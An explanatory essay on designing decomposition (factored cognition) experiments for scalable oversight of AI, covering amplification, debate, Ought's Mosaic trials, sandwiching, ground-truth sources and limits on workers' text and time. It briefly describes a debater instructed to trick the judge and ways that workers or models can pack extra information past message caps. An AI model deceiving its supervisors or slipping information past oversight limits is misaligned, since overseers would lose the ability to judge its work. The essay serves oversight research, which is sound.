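# Designing and measuring decomposition experiments for oversight research

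## What a decomposition experiment tests and what it is made of

In a decomposition experiment, many workers who each see only a small piece of a problem try together to answer a hard question or check someone else's answer. The workers can be people or language models. Each reads a short text, does one small job within a tight limit on time or length, and passes the result to another worker. These experiments come from research on supervising AI systems, where a supervisor may have to judge work that is too long or too difficult for one person to take in. Splitting the judging among many people, or among many weaker AI systems, is one proposed way to do this.

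The general idea is called factored cognition. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from Ought, the non-profit that ran early experiments with human workers, introduces it with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes at a computer to answer a question, but can delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes and can call on 100 copies of its own. The puzzle is which questions the person still could not answer. The *factored cognition hypothesis* is the optimistic answer that people can repeatedly split more or less any task until each piece is small enough for a worker who has little time and no view of the whole, and can then combine the results into a good answer. The modest version holds that such a tree of workers can match one person who works on the problem for as long as it takes, and the ambitious version holds that a big enough tree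 can do much better than anyone.

Two proposals for training AI systems safely need something like this to be true. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, in which a human splits a question into sub-questions, gives them to several copies of an AI model and combines the replies. The model then learns to imitate the team's answers, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. Those answers are worth imitating only if a human with several copies does better than one copy alone, which the paper names as its key assumption.

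*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue for rival answers and a human judge picks the winner. The full case for an answer is a vast tree of points and counterpoints, but the debaters follow a single path down it, and the judge has to settle only the statement where they stop. If no such tree exists, or if the statements at its ends are no easier to check than the original question, the judge is guessing.

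*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats debate, factored cognition and amplification as closely related, but they depend on the hypothesis in different ways. Amplification needs someone who can find a good way to split a question. In debate, the debaters find the split, and the judge only has to recognise a sound step. An experiment in which people fail to think of useful sub-questions is therefore stronger evidence against amplification than against debate.

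Neither of the 2018 papers tested the hypothesis on human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues replaced the human with a hand-written algorithm on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, and wrote that the results "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". Irving and colleagues used an image classifier as the judge in debates about handwritten digits.

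### One question, followed through a tree

In a 2019 talk, Ought's founder Andreas Stuhlmüller gave an example based on the Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British plan from the Second World War to make an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. The *root question*, which the whole tree has to answer, is whether, according to the article, the project could have worked. The worker at the top, who acts as the judge, has not read the article. Two experts have read it. One answers that the project would have failed because of fundamental problems with the approach, and the other that it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. One of the experts has been told to be accurate and honest, and the other to trick the judge. Both answers look plausible to somebody who has never heard of pykrete.

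The worker asks for the best argument that one answer is better than the other, and learns that the television programme *MythBusters* proved that one can build a boat out of pykrete, which favours "could have worked". A second worker is asked how strong this argument is, again with two rival replies: the argument is strong, or some claims refute it. The second worker cannot tell either, and asks two further questions: whether the argument would be refuted if the *MythBusters* team doubted that the method would work at full scale, and whether the team did doubt it. The worker who takes the last question can answer it without any knowledge of the project, by choosing between two quotations from the article. One is about pykrete being bulletproof, and the other reports that the team built a small boat but doubted that anybody could build an aircraft carrier that way.

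The workers now pass their answers back up: the team did have doubts, those doubts refute the argument from the boat, and the argument is therefore weak. Given these answers, the worker at the top picks "fundamental problems".

A *node* is a sub-task in this tree together with the worker who does it. *Messages* are the texts that pass between nodes, with questions going down and answers coming up. *Recombination* is the step in which a worker uses the answers to sub-questions to answer their own question, and at the root it produces the *final answer*. The experimenters score the final answer against the *ground truth*, the answer they treat as correct, in this case because somebody has read the whole article. The *depth* is the number of levels of sub-questions below the root, which is two here. Small errors in a message can make the final answer wrong. If the report from the bottom had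 been "they built a boat", without "small" or the doubts, every worker above could have reasoned perfectly and still chosen the wrong answer.

The Habakkuk tree is a case of *factored evaluation*, in which the workers check answers that other people have produced. In *factored generation* the workers produce the answer themselves, so the worker at the top would have started from a blank page and asked, say, what the ship was to be made of and whether anybody had ever built one from it. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) records the organisation's move from generation to evaluation. The choice affects what a score means, because a random guess between two answers is right half the time and a guess at an open question is almost never right. In factored evaluation, unlike the usual form of debate, no judge sees the whole exchange.

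### Four things to measure

"Does decomposition work?" covers at least four separate questions, and a design that settles one of them may leave the others untouched.

The most basic question is whether workers under tight limits can succeed at all. The comparison is with a single worker under the same limits who has nobody to ask. In the Habakkuk case, this is a judge who sees the two answers and must choose on the spot. If that judge does as well as the tree, the tree has added nothing, perhaps because the question was easy or because the judge already knew about pykrete. Another useful comparison is with a person who has the full text and plenty of time. In Relay, Ought's experiments in which participants worked on a programming puzzle one after another, some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone, so a failure was hard to blame on the division of labour. For amplification,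 beating a lone worker is most of what matters. Christiano and colleagues do not require the collaboration to be efficient; ten agents that together do 10% better than one would still give a useful training signal.

To test whether greater depth helps, an experimenter has to run the same root questions at several depths and hold the limits on each node fixed. An experimenter can easily vary the difficulty of the questions by accident instead. EleutherAI, an open research group, had the language model GPT-3 work out nested arithmetic expressions, either step by step or in one go. Stepwise accuracy fell from 66% at one level of nesting to 17% at three, while accuracy in one go fell from 15% to under 2%. Splitting the work clearly beat not splitting it, but the expressions got harder as the nesting increased, so the fall from 66% to 17% is no evidence that an extra level of decomposition does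 harm. A study by Ought (2020) of claims about movie reviews put the same claims through trees of depth 0, 1 and 2, which is the right comparison for this question.

To account for cost, an experiment needs an *equal-cost baseline*, a method without decomposition that gets the same budget as the whole tree. A tree that beats one worker given 90 seconds may still lose to one worker given three hours. Decomposition can also add a lot of time, as Ought found when a group working in pieces needed at least 1 to 2 hours for reading questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes.

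One such comparison also does not settle the matter for tasks of every length. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a mathematical model of the trade-off for language-model agents. An agent that works through a long task alone accumulates text, which may make it less accurate at each step. Dividing the task keeps each agent's text short, but every handoff to a new agent does some harm. If longer text does no harm, the single agent does at least as well at every length, even when handoffs are harmless too. If longer text does some harm, the better approach depends on the length of the task and the size of the pieces. In one worked case, dividing the task into single steps never beats using a single agent, but dividing it into two-step pieces first does so at 26 steps and always does so from 28 steps on. An experimenter who tested only short tasks, or only the smallest pieces, would have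 concluded that dividing a task never helps.

The designer also has to decide whose effort to count. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures human oversight by how many queries the judge must make to the debate transcript, on the grounds that human time is typically among the most expensive resources. By that measure, a debate can require little oversight even if the debaters use an enormous amount of computation.

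Finally, an experimenter may want to know where a tree fails. A score for the final answer cannot show this, since a poor sub-question, a false answer at the bottom and a careless recombination can all produce the same wrong result at the top. The experimenter can instead replace one part of the tree with something reliable and compare the result with the original run. One such replacement is Ought's *oracle*, a participant with full background information and an unlimited budget who answers chosen sub-questions directly. Ought introduced oracles to save time by skipping the branches it would learn least from, but they also suit this comparison. If a failed tree succeeds once an oracle takes over one branch, the fault was probably in that branch.

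### Why budgets dominate the design

Suppose that every worker above the bottom level asks b sub-questions and that the tree has depth d. The root is one node, the next level has b nodes, the one below it b², and so on down to b^d. The total is

1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1).

A tree with three sub-questions per node and a depth of four has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 nodes. Ought generally allowed 90 seconds per node in its early experiments. At that rate, one root question takes 10,890 seconds, or about three hours of labour. This is a low estimate, because somebody has to return to each of the 40 nodes above the bottom level when the answers come in. If each second visit also gets 90 seconds, the total rises by an hour.

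Small changes to the tree's shape add hours of work. Adding one level brings it to 364 nodes and about nine hours, while adding one sub-question per node at the original depth brings it to 341 nodes and eight and a half hours. Two full levels of the 15-minute thought experiment, with 100 assistants each, would need 10,101 nodes and about 2,500 hours.

A single tree is also only one data point. Fifty root questions at three hours each take 150 hours of work, or 600 if four people do every node independently so that one careless worker cannot ruin a tree. For comparison, seven of Ought's one-hour online sessions in 2018, each with 7 to 10 participants, provided about 50 hours of participant time, some of it spent on discussion.

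Much of the design of these experiments is meant to avoid the work a full tree requires. Oracles cut off whole branches, and language models can take the place of people. A debate follows one path, which at depth four covers 5 nodes instead of 121. Iterated amplification never builds the full tree, because each round of training splits a question only once and leaves the rest to the model. An experiment on whether people can split questions can't use such shortcuts without giving up part of the test.

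### Exploratory and confirmatory experiments

Because these experiments take so many resources, researchers tend to begin with a few trees and change the method as they go. Ought called its 2018 work "exploratory experiments", which were "not aimed at providing substantial evidence for or against" factored cognition. They were meant to improve the software, the strategies and the choice of questions. In 2019 Stuhlmüller estimated that it had taken roughly six months to find a set-up from which researchers could learn anything.

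A confirmatory experiment begins once that work is over. The experimenters decide beforehand how to choose the root questions, what limits to set, which comparison to make, how many trees to run, how to score them and what result would count against the hypothesis. They then keep the method fixed until they have collected the data. Otherwise, they may get a favourable result by choosing the most flattering of many possible analyses, or an unfavourable one only because the workers had not yet learnt the job.

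In 2019, Stuhlmüller hoped for relatively conclusive evidence on limited sets of questions within a year or so. The movie-review study appeared in January 2020, but Ought still described it as exploratory. Ought had chosen the scoring cut-offs after seeing the data, and recommended pre-registering the next study and fixing more of its features in advance. More recent work with language models is not always stricter. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study on working out value-added tax, states its expectations before its measurements, but one of them is that accuracy "may peak" at an intermediate number of workers, which no result could contradict.

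### Who has run what

- **October 2018:** Christiano and colleagues trained models by iterated amplification on five algorithmic problems, with a program doing the splitting.
- **Late 2018:** Ought (2018) ran about 100 participant-hours of experiments, half on Mosaic, its app for trees of questions, and half on Relay.
- **2019:** Ought ran factored evaluation experiments on Wikipedia and magazine articles, as Stuhlmüller described.
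- **January 2020:** Ought published the movie-review study.
- **After GPT-3's release in 2020:** EleutherAI tested that model on nested arithmetic.
- **September 2022:** Ought released a tutorial and a software library for programs that split tasks among calls to a language model.
- **August 2026:** *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (2026) compared grading divided among language-model judges with one judge at the same full budget.
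- **August 2026:** *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* varied how finely to divide one tax task among model workers.
- **September 2026:** *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) compared a single agent with two tiers of agents at equal spend.
- **October 2026:** *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) trained a model to split long documents among sub-agents, and compared it with models that had the entire document in view.

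## Choosing tasks with answers that can be checked

Whether a pykrete aircraft carrier could have worked is a useful question for an experiment because the experimenters can check the answer, although nobody needs a tree of workers to find it.

A good task meets five requirements. The experimenters must be able to score the final answer. A worker with the full context and enough time must be able to reach the correct answer, because otherwise a failed tree may only mean that the question was too hard for anybody. One worker under the experiment's limits must usually fail. The answer should require combining several pieces of information, because if it depends on a single sentence, the experiment mostly measures whether workers can find that sentence. The task should also resemble the open-ended questions that people want oversight for, such as whether a research plan is sound or whether a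 large program does what its makers intended.

A short pilot can check the requirements about the workers. The experimenters give some questions to people with the full context and others to people working alone under the experiment's limits. The gap between the two scores is the room a tree has to show an effect. Suppose lone workers get 80% right and fully informed ones get 90%, on separate sets of fifty questions. That ten-point gap has a standard error of about seven points, so even a tree that closed it completely would be hard to distinguish from chance.

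The more realistic a question is, the harder it can be to score. If a supervisor needs help to judge an answer, there may be nobody who can say whether the help worked. In a project write-up on the forum LessWrong, juan v says that, by definition, researchers cannot study oversight directly on the tasks they care about, because they would not know whether the AI system had done them correctly. They have to settle for tasks that resemble the real ones in some respects and have known answers.

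In *MONACO*, Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the questions natural by asking crowd workers to write ones that a particular kind of person, such as a history professor or an amateur chef, would want answered. One asks whether left-wing parties in European countries are more likely than right-wing ones to have a woman as leader, and the evidence is spread over 719 Wikipedia pages. The average question requires 43 pages and about 67 smaller questions, though the medians are only 12 pages and 23 smaller questions. OpenAI's o3, the best of the 15 models they tested, answered 38.7% of the questions perfectly.

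No single annotator could practically answer such questions, so Wolfson and colleagues produced the correct answers by decomposition. Skilled workers split each question into steps, other workers answered the resulting small questions, and a program combined the answers. People wrote 1,851 questions and 1,315 remained after this process, so people have already managed to split every question in the set. This limits the set's use for testing factored cognition. Researchers could tell when a tree had missed a split that exists, but a tree's success would teach them little about questions that nobody knows how to split.

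### Where the correct answers come from

Ground truth is easiest to get when a program can compute the answer. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) describes word problems made from arithmetic expressions, in which the researchers set the number of operations and digits separately. A language model turns each expression into a short story, and the researchers keep the story only if its numbers match the expression and a solver gets the same answer. They can make the problems harder in a known way, although the stories also get more complicated as the number of operations increases.

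Computed answers have a weakness because the problem usually comes with its own decomposition. For example, the brackets in an arithmetic expression show which part to do first. In a 2018 talk, Ought described arithmetic as perhaps the easiest non-trivial case for a tree of workers, and pointed out that such a tree can in principle run any algorithm. If the tree cannot solve some problem, it is because workers on short tasks could not together come up with the right program. In an arithmetic experiment, the workers already have the program, so the experiment tests only whether they can carry it out.

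Exams come with answer keys, and often with records of how well people do. However, many exam questions test knowledge and require little combining of information. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), three language models limited to 32 tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one) still scored 68–95% on MMLU and ARC, two widely used collections of exam questions. A model that knows the material may not need a decomposition tree to answer such questions. Models may also have memorised the answers to published exams.

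An automatic checker tests whatever answer the worker submits. Project Euler, the website from which Ought took programming puzzles for its Relay experiments, checks the final number. Other checkers can also check the intermediate steps. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), a very small model simplified arithmetic expressions one step at a time. It proposed 16 candidates for each step, and a checker accepted those that agreed with the true solution. If none passed, the program deleted the previous step and tried again.

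If each of 16 proposals had an independent 20% chance of being right, at least one would be right about 97% of the time, so a checker that picks out correct proposals would help the workers a great deal. An experimenter who wants to know what the workers can do by themselves should therefore keep the checker out of the tree and use it only to score the result. Most open-ended questions have no such checker.

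Answers can also come from experts who have read a text that the workers cannot see, as with Ought's Habakkuk question. This source is more flexible because the questions can be about what happened and why, and no algorithm is needed to produce the answers. But two careful readers can disagree about what a text implies, and some claims in Ought's movie-review study were ambiguous. A wrong final answer may therefore be due to an ambiguous question.

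*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives a way to estimate accuracy when no expert knows the correct answer. A cardiologist may not know which disease a patient has but still be sure it is not a heart disease. For a multiple-choice question, the experimenters pick one option at random and ask a specialist in the relevant field whether it is correct. If the specialist rules it out, the experimenters check whether the AI system also avoided it.

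A correct answer always avoids the option that the specialist has ruled out. A wrong answer avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1), since the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of the wrong options. If the system avoids the ruled-out option in a share q of cases, its accuracy A is therefore

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options and a q of 90%, the accuracy is 70%. The estimate is noisier than one from ordinary labels. At this accuracy, the experimenters need almost four such judgements to match the precision of one ordinary label. The method also requires specialists who are reliable about their own field and a question whose options divide neatly among them. It gives only an average over many questions, so it could show how often a set of trees succeeded but could not identify all the trees that failed.

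### EleutherAI's experiments with GPT-3

EleutherAI's arithmetic experiments show what researchers can test when answers can be computed, and how much the results depend on the task. A program generated nested expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, and GPT-3 saw ten solved examples before each new one. In the stepwise condition, the examples included every line of working and the model could write its own. In the direct condition, the examples gave only the result, and the model had to answer without writing any working. The second task used functions, each of which called the previous one twice, so the work roughly doubled with each level.

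| Task | Depth | Split into steps | Direct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nested expressions | 1 | 66.35% | 15.40% |
| Nested expressions | 2 | 39.45% | 4.40% |
| Nested expressions | 3 | 17.20% | 1.60% |
| Branched functions | 1 | 22.0% | 2.8% |
| Branched functions | 2 | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| Branched functions | 3 | 0.9% | 0.0% |

The stepwise condition also gave GPT-3 more computation, because the model does some processing for every token. EleutherAI controlled for this by adding blank tokens to the direct condition until the two were the same length. Accuracy fell slightly, to 13.90% at depth 1, so the extra processing alone does not explain the gain.

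For nested expressions, GPT-3 wrote all the steps in one continuous text and could look back at everything it had written. The result is good evidence that small steps help, but no evidence that isolated workers could pass those steps to one another. Some failures also had little to do with arithmetic. At depth 3, 46.25% of the replies had the wrong number of steps or contained an expression that the scoring program could not read, often because of unbalanced brackets.

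The branched task was closer to a real decomposition tree. GPT-3 received one request to list the function values it needed and another to combine them. EleutherAI concluded that factoring also works when there is a lot of branching. That is fair at depth 1 but generous at depth 3, where the model got fewer than 1% right. EleutherAI's published example prompts for this task also contain mistakes. In one, the definitions make g(5) depend on f(6) and f(2), but the worked example has f(3) and f(7) instead. Another gives f(5) as 5 and then calculates with 44, the correct value. If GPT-3 worked from prompts like these, faulty instructions may account for part of the low scores.

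EleutherAI then tried MathQA, a set of word problems with five answer options each, so guessing would score 20%. GPT-3 scored 21.81% without examples, and 20.77% and 22.48% in two versions with five examples. Giving GPT-3 worked solutions made almost no difference. EleutherAI suggested that the solutions in the data were messy and left out the hardest part, which is choosing the right calculation. For example, a solver may have to realise that distance equals speed times time, but the written solution often just uses the formula.

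This was a failure of the individual steps. A tree can't make up for workers who can't answer the smallest sub-questions, and an experimenter who had run only MathQA might have concluded that decomposition was useless. It is worth testing some of these sub-questions separately before building trees.

### Newer models and old tasks

EleutherAI chose arithmetic partly because GPT-3 was so bad at it. By the end of 2025, researchers could no longer assume that a model would be bad at arithmetic. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) asked a range of models to evaluate expressions with five to seven operations on numbers between −99 and 99, without writing any working before the answer. GPT-3.5 got 6.7% right, Claude Opus 4.5 got 46.8% and Gemini 3 Pro got 53.2%.

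Small changes to the prompt greatly affected these scores. Repeating the problem ten times in the prompt raised Opus 4.5 to 59.8% and Gemini 3 Pro to 68.3%. Counting from 1 to 100 before the answer helped Opus 4.5 almost as much but made Gemini 3 Pro much worse. EleutherAI's blank padding had not helped GPT-3, but with current models, an experimenter should try several prompts before deciding that a single worker can't do a task.

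Questions that chain facts together have the same problem. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* gives the example "which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of such two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones without chain-of-thought reasoning, even though they seem to call for answering sub-questions separately and combining the results.

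One remedy is to generate harder problems. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a generator for algebra problems that lets the experimenter increase the nesting without changing the rest of the structure. *CombEval* (2026) does something similar for counting problems, with 300 at each depth from one to four. It found that accuracy fell as depth increased, even for strong models such as GPT-5.5. Another remedy is to use a weaker worker. The model in the step-checking experiment had only about 2.5 million parameters, and the researchers trained it themselves, so they could control how much worked reasoning it had seen.

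Both remedies restore the gap between one worker and a tree, but neither makes the task more like judging a research plan. The gap may also depend on making the model answer without reasoning first, a restriction nobody would place on a model used as a supervisor. On a separate set of competition problems, Opus 4.5 solved 45% when it had to answer at once and 91% when it could reason first. A better task is one that a single worker fails because there is too much to read or because it lacks the expertise, since both limits would also apply in practice.

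### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a type of experiment called *sandwiching*, which builds this difficulty into the choice of people. The researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only judge at the end whether the group succeeded. The non-experts are in the position that everybody may be in with later systems, except that the experts can still tell whether they went wrong.

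Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chat model that often made mistakes. One set of questions came from MMLU and the other from QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, too little to read the story. The experiment used answer keys in place of experts, and the expert scores below are published estimates.

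| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY with a time limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit | 90.0% | 93.5% |

A decomposition experiment needs a large gap between the performance of a lone person and that of an expert, and these tasks have one. Anthropic scores a similar gap in its experiments where a weak model supervises a strong one. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it reaches its best possible performance. On the same scale, with the lone person at 0 and the expert at 1, a person using the model scored about 0.55 on MMLU and 0.63 on QuALITY.

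The result is less solid than the table suggests. Each task had only five participants, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each because that person did too well alone, scoring 84% on MMLU or 89% on QuALITY. The design requires people who need help, which justifies the exclusions, but they also make it harder to see when help is useless. Participants learned the correct answer after every question, which no real supervisor could. At its highest confidence level, 99%, the combined vote was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that other research has found the benefits of working with AI to depend heavily on the task.

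Some participants began to decompose the MMLU questions on their own. They asked the model whether each answer option was true or false, and cleared the conversation between options so that earlier replies could not influence later ones. The setup was still not factored cognition, because one person could see the whole question and chat freely with the model.

Sandwiching experiments can use open-ended tasks instead of multiple-choice questions. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a user with little knowledge of software development works with a model on a requirements document for a program, and an expert who did not help write it evaluates it. This task is much closer to the work people want to supervise, but its ground truth is less definite because it rests on an expert's judgement of a document that could be good in many different ways.

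### Hidden information and missing skill

Bowman and colleagues used two tasks that are difficult for different reasons. QuALITY has an *information gap*, because participants could understand the story but had no time to read it. On MMLU, participants saw the whole question but did not know enough to answer it, which is a *skill gap*.

An experimenter can set an information gap precisely by choosing how many words a worker sees, and can remove it by showing the worker the rest. This kind of gap also fits the factored cognition hypothesis, which concerns capable workers who lack time and context. But a quotation is often enough to close the gap. Participants who worked on QuALITY asked the model for the passage containing the answer, searched for it in the story and read it themselves. A person who supervises a much more capable system may be able to read every line of its work and still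 not understand it, so a method's success across an information gap is only weak evidence that it would work there.

A skill gap comes closer, because no single quotation can teach someone organic chemistry. It is also harder to control, as the two excluded participants show, because people differ in what they already know and may learn during the experiment. If a tree of unskilled workers fails, the experimenters cannot easily tell whether the decomposition was bad or the smallest pieces still required knowledge that nobody in the tree had, the same problem that arose with MathQA.

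In experiments that rely on a skill gap between people, the experts learned their subject from other people, so explanations, textbooks and agreed terms exist for everything the novice is missing. An AI system better than every expert might rely on ideas that no one has explained yet. An experiment whose most skilled participants are human cannot include this case, even with better recruitment.

The information gap seems the better choice for a first test of whether people can split questions at all, because a failure is easier to interpret. Researchers also need evidence from tests with a skill gap before claiming that decomposition would let people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

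### The hardest exercise in the textbook

One proposed test asks a group of people who have not read a mathematics textbook to solve its hardest exercises, with each person working for only a short time. In its 2018 talk, Ought discussed a milder version that uses a problem from halfway through the book and gives each worker 15 minutes. The problem has a known answer that a student who has worked through the book can find, but a newcomer with 15 minutes almost certainly can't.

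Giving the workers the book would not be enough. A student who reaches the middle of the book has solved many easier problems and built up concepts and a sense of what to try. The workers in the tree would have to replace this experience with written notes passed from one to the next, and Ought was not sure how to do that. The amount of work is also a problem. If a student needs 100 hours to get that far, that is 400 shifts of 15 minutes, not counting the time spent explaining things to the next person.

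Rafael Harth (2020), in the discussion below *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*, raised the possibility that amplification could work even though nobody ever managed such a demonstration with people. Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, agreed. He thought that a few people could not be expected to solve hard textbook exercises without additional tricks, and that Ought had probably never expected it either. Ought had discussed ways to get larger trees from early on, such as automating some of the splitting or reusing recorded work. In Shah's view, Ought picked very hard tasks because a success would help make the case for safety, and did not intend a failure to show that factored cognition was wrong.

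The reply is convincing, but it implies that a failed experiment is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. Suppose a researcher gives the hypothesis a 50% chance of being true, and thinks a small tree would solve the exercise 5% of the time if it is true and never if it is false. A success would prove the hypothesis. A failure, which is much more likely, would lower the researcher's confidence only from 50% to about 49%. Such an experiment can take hundreds of hours of work and barely change what anyone believes.

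The textbook is more useful if the experimenters start near the beginning. They can take exercises from successive chapters, keep the limits on each worker fixed, and find where the tree stops doing better than a lone worker. If the tree gets through three chapters and fails at the fourth, they can check what a reader needs to have learned before the fourth chapter and whether the workers' notes contained it.

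## Limiting how much each worker can read, write and do

Experimenters have to limit workers so that no one can read everything and answer the question alone. Without a limit, that is the sensible strategy for the person at the top of any tree. If a worker with the whole textbook and a hundred hours solved the exercise, they would have done so as an ordinary student, and the experimenters would learn nothing about decomposition.

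Limits also put workers in the position of a supervisor who has too much to read. A worker with only a few minutes can't build up much private understanding, so most of the tree's reasoning has to appear in messages, which the experimenters can read afterwards.

Security is another reason to limit text. A long message leaves more room for an argument that misleads a worker, who may then mislead others. If messages were short enough, designers could check in advance how a worker responds to every possible one. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million two-word messages, few enough to try them all on a model. Real experiments allow whole paragraphs, so a tree's success in such an experiment is almost no evidence of this kind of security.

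### How Mosaic worked

In Ought's Mosaic app, a participant saw one *workspace* at a time, which is the screen for a single node. The participant could answer the question there or ask sub-questions, each of which opened a new workspace for somebody to work on.

Every workspace had a time budget. Participants used it up by working there, and could pass some of it to any sub-question they asked. Suppose a workspace has ten minutes. The participant reads for 90 seconds, gives four minutes to each of two sub-questions and has 30 seconds left to combine the answers. If all the time for sub-questions comes out of the parent's budget, the tree can never use more time than the root started with. But participants have to guess how hard a sub-question is before anyone has tried it, and a bad guess can leave a branch unfinished.

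Longer texts stayed behind *pointers*, links that a worker can pass on without opening. In Ought's *Patchwork*, a command-line program from the same year, a worker can ask a sub-question, rewrite a scratchpad, unlock a pointer or reply. The answer to the first sub-question appears only as a label, which the worker can put into a second question without knowing the answer. If the worker unlocks it, the program pauses the node until the answer is ready. A worker with room for only a few lines can therefore delegate work on an entire book. Ought's *Networks of Workspaces*, a design note, suggested labelling every paragraph and list item automatically, so that workers could refer to exactly the piece they meant.

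Mosaic could also cap the number of characters going into and out of a workspace. The cap has to count the text behind any pointer the worker opens. Otherwise, a worker could read a whole chapter by opening a one-word pointer.

Finally, Ought needed a way to assign people to workspaces. In mid-2018 Mosaic could not divide work among several users, and Ought planned to have a human manager assign tasks to about five participants. The manager's job turned out to be harder than expected, so Ought wrote an automatic scheduler. It kept two people from working in the same workspace, spread the work evenly over the root questions and made sure that sub-questions had answers before anyone returned to the parent question. A scheduler also helps an experiment because a human manager, who sees the whole tree, might unintentionally give the hardest nodes to the best people.

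### The SAT experiments

Between 7 and 10 people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations took part in each of the seven one-hour Mosaic sessions in late 2018, which totalled about 50 participant-hours. In six of the sessions, they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, a test for admission to American universities. All but the last session had time limits, usually 90 seconds per workspace.

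The groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought estimated that a question one person could answer in 5 to 10 minutes took at least 1 to 2 hours when worked on in pieces, roughly twelve times as long. Each new worker has to understand a question without its background and then write an answer that makes sense to a stranger. Since the sessions lasted an hour and a group often had several questions to answer (five in the second session), most of the trees were unlikely to be finished.

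These failures are therefore weak evidence against factored cognition. Ought was confident that the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, but the sessions did not test this. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

In earlier internal trials, Ought asked participants to hold back, for instance by not using all their time or not opening too many pointers. It then switched to letting them do anything that Mosaic allowed. This makes results easier to interpret, because nobody has to guess how strictly each participant followed the request. Some habits still needed agreement, such as whether to return unused time or spend all of it. Participants also discussed strategy and problems in a chat during the sessions, and Mosaic's limits did not cover what they wrote there.

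### Limiting time or limiting text

The 90-second limit forced people to divide the work, but Ought concluded that the frantic pace might be making the problems harder than necessary. It became more optimistic about limiting bandwidth instead, for example by letting each workspace read and write at most 400 characters.

A time limit restricts reading, thinking and typing together. A person who reads 240 words a minute can read 360 words, or about 2,000 characters, in 90 seconds, but then has no time to think or write. Somebody who reads and types quickly can evade much of the limit, while a slow typist may know the answer but run out of time to type it. If the tree fails, the experimenters can't easily tell whether the workers lacked information or time.

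Under a 400-character cap, everyone gets the same amount of text and can think about it for as long as they like. This tests the factored cognition hypothesis more directly than a time limit does. It also suits experiments that compare people with language models, since 90 seconds isn't a comparable limit for a model. However, one participant could spend an hour on a single paragraph, which would make the experiment expensive. Adding a generous time limit would prevent this without rushing people.

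Workers can evade a text cap by packing more information into each character. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) tested this with language models. One agent had a manual of yes-or-no service decisions, another knew which error code to look up, and messages were capped at 64 tokens. When the first agent had to send the manual's entries before learning which code was needed, the final reader got 74 of 100 cases right. When the second agent sent the code first, the reader got all 100 right. But once a program compressed the manual into a dense encoding, all 64 entries of the larger version fitted under the same cap, and sending the error code first no longer helped.

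When the manual had 1,024 entries, its compressed version fitted into 256 tokens, but the reader answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly with a limit of 4,096 reasoning tokens. With a limit of 32,768, it answered all 25 correctly. A cap on text can thus turn a reading problem into a decoding problem, and an experimenter who reports only message length will miss the extra work.

Answers can also be too short to be useful. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent knew what a customer had ordered and another knew the product's specifications. When each agent reported only a probability that the two matched, the best way of combining the reports gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. A reader who received the agents' facts instead got all 60 right. Suppose there are two equally common types of connector. An agent who knows only which type the customer ordered will always report a 50% chance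 of a match, and so will an agent who knows only which type arrived. Both reports are correct, but combining them doesn't show whether the connectors match. An experiment that lets workers return only a verdict and a confidence level may fail for this reason, however skilled the workers are at reasoning.

### A 5,000-character text under a 400-character cap

Suppose workers have to answer a question about a 5,000-character text. Each can read 400 characters and write a note of up to 100, and the question doesn't count toward the reading limit.

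The text is 5,000 characters long and each worker can read 400, so the tree needs 13 leaf nodes (5,000/400 = 12.5). Each leaf worker writes a note, and a worker at the next level can read four notes, so the tree needs 4 middle nodes. The root worker reads the 4 middle notes and answers the question. The tree has 18 nodes in total, and the final answer depends on 400 characters of notes, or 8% of the length of the original text.

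With a reading cap of R characters and notes of N characters, a tree of depth d can cover at most

R × (R/N)^d

characters of text. Here, this is 400 at depth 0, then 1,600, then 6,400. Halving both caps leaves the ratio R/N at four, but the tree can now cover only 3,200 characters at depth 2 and needs another level. Changing one cap at a time has very different effects.

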